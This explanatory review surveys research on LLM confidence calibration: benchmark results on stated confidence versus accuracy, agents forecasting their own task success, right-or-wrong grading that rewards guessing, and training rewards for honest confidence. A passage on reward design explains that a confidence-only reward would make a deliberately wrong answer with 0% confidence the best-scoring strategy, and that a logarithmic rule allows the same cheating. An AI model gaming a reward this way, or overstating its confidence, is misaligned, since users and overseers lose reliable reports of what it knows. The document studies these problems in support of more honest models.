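*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The others were Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. For most sets, the researchers prompted each model for brief reasoning, an answer, and a probability that was "an honest reflection" of the chance that the answer was right. They registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick the most striking measure afterwards.

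Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Those figures depend on the mix of questions, because the models were overconfident on four question sets and underconfident on two. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT) | 84% | 59% | +25 |
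| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Guessing a person's age at death (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension from the US college admission test (SAT) | 82% | 94% | −12 |

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. The table shows that confidence varies less than accuracy. It does not point to a special bias about hard questions, because a model that wrote 88% beside every answer would show the same effect.

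A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. On the logic puzzles, four models got at least 95% right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Those seven still stated average confidence of 64% to 90%. GPT-4o was right on 36% of the puzzles, but its stated confidence averaged 86%. The set has only 86 puzzles because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a readable form.

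The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. It gives a model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For a 25-year-old man, a model might guess 78 and state a 35% chance of being within five years. Official US life tables supply the true probability for any such guess, so researchers can check a single stated probability without collecting many outcomes.

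When they had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average and the true probability was 10%. Within 20 years, they stated 81% and the true probability was 92%. Reasoning models did far better than the others:

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability that the guess is close enough | 54% | 53% |
| Average stated confidence | 54% | 67% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
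| Correlation between stated confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty (0 = none) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The two groups guessed almost equally well, and both came close to the best possible average of 57%, so the difference between them is in their confidence. In the last row, a value of 1 would mean that confidence did not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, with an average confidence of 80%.

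Some of the models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the reasoning behind each answer, and it found clear use of specific table values in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But memorization cannot fully explain the models' calibration. Only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers showed such use, and its ECE of 0.040 was less than half that of the best non-reasoning model. This result calls for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4 is closely related to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

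### ConfidenceBench: the most accurate model and the best calibrated

LifeEval's reasoning models date from 2025. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested newer ones, 15 in all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and keep them private so that the answers cannot leak into training data. There are 50 of each type:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
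- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- the exact word at a given place in a well-known book
- facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

In the prompt, the researchers asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. When a model refused to answer, the researchers recorded a random answer with 25% confidence. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

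The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the Brier score a model would get if it stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If a model's actual score is lower than this, varying its confidence between questions improved its score.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
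| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

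Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The two effectively tied on the Brier score, the study's main measure, since their scores agree to three decimals and Gemini's varied by about 0.012 between runs. Gemini's score owed more to accuracy, while Claude's confidence brought its score 44% below the fixed-confidence figure, compared with 28% for Gemini. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but had a 50% reduction.

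Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what a random guesser gets by always stating 25%. This comparison disadvantages models of middling accuracy. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% scores 0.22, although it is perfectly calibrated. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random guesser but better than it would have with a fixed confidence, so its stated confidence carried information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating the same confidence for every answer. Most of its stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether the answers were right.

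Nearly all the models did well on the calculations in both accuracy and calibration. On the unknowable facts, the strong models tended to state 25% confidence but were right much more often than that, presumably because some options were more likely than others. The prompt had told them that 25% meant guessing, which may explain part of their underconfidence.

Within each family, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, but the last two scores are too close to tell which setting is better. Flash-Lite scored poorly despite its recent release.

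These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, and none of the 15 models belongs to the Gemini 4 family. Developers' reports on newer models may also measure something other than calibration. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. This shows that Mythos 5.1 is more willing to answer, but not how often it is right when it states 90% confidence.

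### Numbers, hedging words and token probabilities

A model can also convey doubt without a number, by writing "probably" or "might". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared such words with stated numbers and token probabilities in 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used a single prompt to ask each model for short reasoning, an answer and its uncertainty in both words and numbers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then rated how much doubt the wording expressed.

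Hedging words performed best, beating the next method by roughly 10% in both ECE and AUROC. The result is less reliable than the number of models suggests, because the researchers had checked the judge only in a small experiment. They also found that small models often ignored the instructions. The judge rated those responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, which raised the AUROC. In such cases a good score shows that garbled responses tend to be wrong, but is little evidence of what the model knew.

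Across the 80 models, ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated for hedging words and only weakly related for the other signals. A developer who picks a model for its low ECE therefore learns very little about whether its confidence will help catch errors. A model's accuracy did not indicate the quality of its confidence either. A large Qwen3 model in reasoning mode got about 67% of the questions right, about 15 percentage points less than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1, but its confidence was among the best by all three methods.

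Because the Qwen3 models had similar training, Tao and colleagues could isolate some influences on calibration and discrimination. Larger models were generally better at both, though the gains levelled off. Reasoning mode helped further. Post-training improved all three signals, whereas OpenAI had found that it worsened the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities. AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

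A ranking of methods like this one holds only for the measurement procedure used. In Kim and Kang's experiment, described in the previous section, the same answers from five small open models had an average token probability of 15% when the models saw only the question and 73% when they saw the original prompt, which asked for both an answer and a confidence level.

Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high on average after the full prompt. The bare question therefore gave the lower expected calibration error on hard sets, where accuracy was low, and the full prompt gave the lower error on easier ones.

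One might expect a change of context to shift all the probabilities together and leave their order alone. It did not:

| Confidence signal, same answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence appears better than the other signal at finding errors when the bare question is used, but worse when the full prompt is used. Switching between the two changed the AUROC gap between the signals by an average of 0.189 across the 20 combinations of model and question set, more than the 0.145 gap under the bare question. The change was in the same direction in all 20, and it also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. For a model that must decide whether to give its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend using the prompt that produced the answer,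 since that is the context in use. A correction fitted in one context did not work in the other.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy also depends on how answers are graded. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. On the sets where they compared this rule with requiring an exact match, accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower under exact match, so the same stated confidence was further above accuracy.

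Researchers also put answers of their own choosing into the response and had the model write only the probability. On average, a correct answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of these pairs both answers received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. The form of an answer made a bigger difference than its correctness, as the reference form on TriviaQA received 11 points more than an equally correct alternative. A small model's stated confidence is therefore an unreliable check on answers from elsewhere.

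### From one kind of question to another

In the results from Michael and colleagues, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy varies, so users can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 15 points. Each cell gives the average stated confidence, then the accuracy.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Supplied answers | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 76% / 52% | 79% / 93% |
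| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% / 45% | 96% / 52% | 83% / 99% |
| o3 | 82% / 97% | 54% / 52% | 76% / 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 97% | 60% / 52% | 93% / 99% |

GPT-4o's stated confidence was 50 points too high on the puzzles and 14 points too low on the reading questions, so a developer who had tested it only on reading would have judged it underconfident. Where o3's confidence was noticeably off, it was always off in the same direction, but its ECE still ranged from 0.02 on the supplied answers to 0.22 on reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to consistent calibration across tasks, though its ECE reached 0.15 on the true-or-false trivia, where it stated 99% confidence and was right 85% of the time.

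In the supplied-answer task, unlike the others, the prompt told the model that it had already given the answer and asked only how likely that answer was to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96%, but 52% of the answers were true, so its average for the false ones must have been at least 91%. o3's average of 54% is close to the share of true answers, but it does not show whether o3 gave higher figures to the true answers than to the false ones.

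Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested whether models remain calibrated when the question includes a picture. They used several benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
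| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |

GPT-4.1 was overconfident across a wide range of confidence levels, so its accuracy plus its ECE approximates its average stated confidence. That was about 97% on both sets, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on the second. o3 was much better calibrated. Higher accuracy does not explain this, since o1 was only three points less accurate on MMMU-Pro but had five times the ECE. Xuan and colleagues credit o3's training to use images within its reasoning, but they could not test this directly because OpenAI's models differ in many other ways. o3 was poorly calibrated on MathVista, another mathematics benchmark, with an ECE of 0.242.

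A further test gave the models the same problems as images and as text, such as a function's graph and its formula. On mathematics, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.111 with images and 0.007 with text, while that of InternVL3, an open model, was 0.339 with images and 0.007 with text. The text versions were much easier for the models, so their near-certainty was justified only for text. Across all subjects, only o3 had a lower ECE with images (0.037) than with text (0.081). These figures all measure calibration, not how well any of the models could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

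### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Users would like to know early whether it will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at any step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The probability that the current step is right would be a poor target, because a long task usually has many acceptable routes.

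Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better on either measure, although the Claude models did improve on both.

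The researchers then offered each model nine jobs in a row. The model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and saw the results of the jobs it had accepted. With these payoffs, a model should accept a job whenever its true chance of success is above 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, so a model that accepts every job roughly breaks even.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and made almost nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to turn down about half and began to make a profit, although its AUROC did not improve. Turning down offers at random would have earned nothing, so it must already have been able to rank the tasks to some extent, and experience taught it to be more selective.

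Barkan and colleagues found that all the models chose roughly as their own forecasts implied, and that their poor choices came from inaccurate forecasts. The penalty for wrong answers never changed in this study, and the researchers estimated each model's attitude to risk from its choices. This made consistency easier to achieve than in the study in the first section, where models ignored rising penalties, so the two results may not conflict.

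Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 500 real software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked them after every call to forecast whether they would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step.

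In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found much the same in newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. In one version, it gave its estimate before the work and saw only the task. In another, it gave its estimate afterwards and also saw the proposed change. In a third, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

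| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimates are more than 30 points too high, and they barely distinguish success from failure. Forecasts made before the work seem slightly better at this than those made after it, perhaps because a neat-looking change raises confidence. But with 100 tasks, each AUROC is uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, so the difference could be chance.

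Reducing a model's overconfidence does not necessarily help it distinguish its successes from its failures. A search for bugs cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered the estimates for successes and failures by nearly the same amount. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01. Such a correction cannot improve the AUROC of 0.58, so it mostly pulls every estimate towards the 35% success rate. For Gemini and Claude, the search for bugs seemed to add some information, since their estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

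Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through, which was 31 points too high, to 17% at three quarters, which was 10 points too low. The estimates fell on successful tasks as well as on failures, so a drop was not a reliable warning of failure.

Agents' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better at the end of long research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The models searched the web to answer obscure factual questions in English and Chinese and expert-level academic questions, and stated a confidence at every step. The confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat token probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For two models, the researchers also compared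 it with agreement among eight separate attempts on the obscure factual questions, which takes eight times as much computation. Last-step confidence did better in both, whereas in 2023 agreement had usually been the better signal.

The results probably differ from those for programming because a research agent can check its answer. Once it has found a candidate, it can look up whether the person or event fits each part of the question, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could not run the code they were judging. Consistent with this, the last-step AUROC was about 0.79 on the academic questions, where a search is less likely to show whether an answer is right, and 0.89 on the obscure questions in English.

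Halfway through the research tasks, none of the signals had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing their approach during a search. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence dropped from 70% to 55% over four searches as it changed its approach, then rose to 95% when it found the right man. Its early confidence levels applied to lines of search that it soon abandoned. On the English questions, 87% of attempts included at least one such change, and confidence became more informative after the last one.

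Even the 0.85 needs careful reading, because *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that a score pooled over many tasks mixes foresight with differences in how hard the tasks are and how far along the agent is. As with the quiz questions in the first section, an agent can get a respectable AUROC just by being less confident on hard tasks. That may not matter much when deciding whether to accept an answer, but it does when deciding whether to stop an attempt halfway. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish, then starting again if its final confidence was low, worked better than interrupting it when its confidence dipped.

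## Why stated confidence departs from accuracy, and what training changes

Current models still overstate their confidence on hard questions and long tasks, partly because of how developers test and train them. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing but doesn't reward accurate confidence levels. Training that scores the stated confidence level as well as the answer removes much of the error in those levels, but it works less well on kinds of questions that the training did not include.

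### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model taking such a test should never decline to answer, because an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and declining scores none. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date, which has about one chance in 365 of being right, scores higher on average on such a test than admitting ignorance.

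Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". They therefore doubt that adding special tests for invented facts would help much, because a model that expressed uncertainty would still lose points on the other benchmarks.

They propose charging for errors and putting the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The average score from answering is then

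$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. An error loses 1 point if the threshold is 0.5 and 9 points if it is 0.9, the same penalty as in the first section's example.

If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, no single model can do best at every penalty, because higher penalties favor more cautious models. If the question states the confidence threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right is above it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Researchers can check it without asking for a confidence number, by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. But announcing a penalty may not be enough, since the models in the study described in the first section did not abstain more often as the penalty rose.

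This argument explains why models answer when they should decline. It explains inflated confidence numbers only indirectly, because a right-or-wrong test grades only the answer, and adding "95%" doesn't change the score.

### Does training for reasoning make models overconfident?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model generates many responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

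In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They then asked for stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training. The last row of the table shows their own method, which also rewards accurate confidence.

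| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | New sets accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

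With the ordinary reward, ECE on HotpotQA improved, but apparently only because accuracy did. The model was wrong 37% of the time, and its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. On the new datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE got worse.

Wang, Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Training on mathematics with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.315 but raised it on general questions from 0.469 to 0.515. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked the same model on problems from a mathematics competition during training. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

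The effect of standard reinforcement learning on calibration varies between models. Li, He and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *From Sampling to Cognition*, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.265 to 0.309 in Llama-3-8B but fell from 0.273 to 0.182 in Mistral-7B.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, although the two were almost equally accurate.

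Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the long reasoning itself, in which a model tries alternatives and goes back over its steps. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and got worse when they removed these behaviours. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

Qwen3-32B should provide the cleanest comparison because the same model can answer with or without long reasoning. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.063 with long reasoning and 0.207 without. However, the paper's tables list the same sixteen figures for the reasoning mode as for QwQ, a different model, so a copying error seems likely.

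The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Damani and colleagues measured how rewarding right answers affects one model. Yoon and colleagues compared finished models, and the ordinary versions had been through their own post-training, which may also have made them overconfident. Long reasoning can give a model more evidence about whether its answer is right, but a reward for right answers does not teach it to report that evidence. When Damani and colleagues prompted their conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on the new sets improved only from 0.46 to 0.39.

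### Why squared error rewards honesty

Training can reward the stated confidence as well as the answer, but the effect depends on the scoring formula. Suppose an answer has a true chance of 0.6 of being right. Under the Brier score, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while stating 1 gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The general formula from the first section, $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, is lowest when the stated confidence *c* equals the true chance *p*.

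A penalty equal to the absolute difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) would encourage exaggeration. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, stating 0.6 would give an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stating 1 would give only 0.40.

With the Brier score, researchers also only have to mark each answer right or wrong, whereas Lin and colleagues calculated target confidence levels for GPT-3.

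### ConfTuner: scoring every number the model might write

A model that is about to state a percentage has a probability for each number from 0 to 100, and it then writes one of them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to all these possibilities at once. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing *i* per cent, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

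$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model had a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "50%". The penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. Training lowers this penalty by making lower percentages more likely after similar answers. The researchers prove that the average penalty is lowest when the model always writes the percentage closest to its true chance of being right.

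Three models were trained on HotpotQA, then tested on it and on four other datasets covering school mathematics, trivia, questions with implicit reasoning steps, and common misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | After | Average ECE on four new sets before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

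The gains were smaller on the new sets and varied a lot. Llama's ECE on trivia fell from 0.190 to 0.039, but on the questions with implicit steps it fell only from 0.147 to 0.139. Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on. Models trained on percentages also discriminated better when they had to answer "high", "medium" or "low".

### A reward for the answer and the number

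ConfTuner trains the number written after an answer. Damani and colleagues train the answer, the reasoning and the number together by subtracting the squared confidence error from the usual reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - (\text{confidence} - \text{correctness})^2$$

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 with 90% confidence and −0.01 with 10% confidence.

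With the full reward, a model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns an average of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An honest answer with a 50% chance earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. If the reward contained only the confidence term, the deliberately wrong answer would be the best strategy, because its squared error is zero.

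Some proper scoring rules don't prevent this cheating. Suppose the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

As the table above shows, the method reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with little loss of accuracy. On the new sets its ECE was also the lowest, but still large at 0.21. In a second experiment, the model trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on new subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the ordinary reward.

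The researchers also tested the effect of the reward separately from that of the uncertainty analysis the model writes before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, the model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the new sets. The conventionally trained model did much worse even with the analysis (0.34 and 0.39), so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Researchers disagree about whether this reward harms accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that it creates a conflict. If an overconfident model is somewhat more confident when it is right, training it to answer correctly more often also tends to raise its confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Their method avoids this by applying one reward to the reasoning text and another to the confidence number. On five sets of mathematics problems, it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and was 4.3 percentage points more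 accurate than the method of Damani and colleagues. But when Wang, Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on the same model, they found almost equal accuracy on mathematics (64.7% and 65.3%), both slightly above the 64.2% from the ordinary reward. Whether the reward reduces accuracy may therefore depend on the details of training.

Li, He and colleagues train stated confidence towards a different target, based on ten sampled answers to each question. The target is mainly the share of right answers, adjusted for how much the wrong ones agree. It is 25% if all ten answers are wrong and identical, and 0% if all ten are wrong and different. The researchers reason that repeating one error reflects a firm false belief. That is a reasonable way to describe belief, but 0% would be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the answer. Calibration was still good overall, with average ECE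 falling from 0.254 to 0.064 over six sets of questions.

### Why models keep writing high numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any confidence training. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers call this starting distribution the confidence prior, which is unrelated to the prior probabilities in Bayes' theorem.

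A simplified case shows why this habit is hard to break. Suppose a model can write only "95%" or "30%", and answers of a certain kind have a 30% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.63 for writing "95%" and 0.21 for writing "30%". Training pushes the model towards "30%" with a strength equal to the probability of writing it multiplied by the difference between its penalty and the model's current average penalty. If the model writes "30%" half the time, the push is 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.11. If it writes "30%" once in a hundred times, the push is 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. Learning is therefore about 25 times slower in the second case, where the model most needs to change.

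After training with the reward used by Damani and colleagues, the model's confidence still varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that trained models' confidence stayed on a few values, which were the same for right and wrong answers. It proposes a method that adjusts the confidence directly instead of sampling a number and then rewarding it.

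Wang, Luo and colleagues instead add a training stage before the reinforcement learning to get the model used to writing a wide range of confidence levels. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own correctness. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a right response gets 70% and a wrong one 20%. These targets average 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, the same as the success rate. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each target level, but learns to imitate the reasoning only from right responses.

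| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics ECE | AUROC | General questions ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| Preparatory stage only | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward only | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| Preparatory stage, then the reward | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

The combination was best on every measure. The preparatory stage also improved ECE and AUROC with four other reward methods. The preparatory stage alone was not enough (second row), because on general questions ECE fell but AUROC got worse. The reward alone (third row) raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82, which suggests that a narrow starting range slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

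### A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how easily a sensible choice of training data can remove what the model is meant to learn. Before training, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli preregistered a plan to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and train the model to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only questions for which the model's most common answer was right.

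The training failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including the hundreds that the model never got right, so nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, and the model could fit them by writing "95%" every time.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on the targets matching the questions. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same as in the failed version, so training on false answers does not explain the loss.

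The rescued model stated almost no confidence levels other than 5% and 95%. It gave each to about half its answers, and 22% of the answers marked 5% were right, compared with 77% of those marked 95%. A user could therefore rely on the higher number to mark answers that were more likely to be right, but not on the numbers themselves, each of which was off by more than 17 percentage points. The training data also explain this pattern. The model got 85% of the questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so it saw few examples with a target in between. Cacioli describes the rescue as exploratory because it involved one model, one training run and a change made after seeing the first result.

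### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

The untrained Gemma model's internal state held more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence did. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can fit a weighted sum of these activations, called a linear probe, to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. Cacioli's main probe did this for Gemma's answers with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

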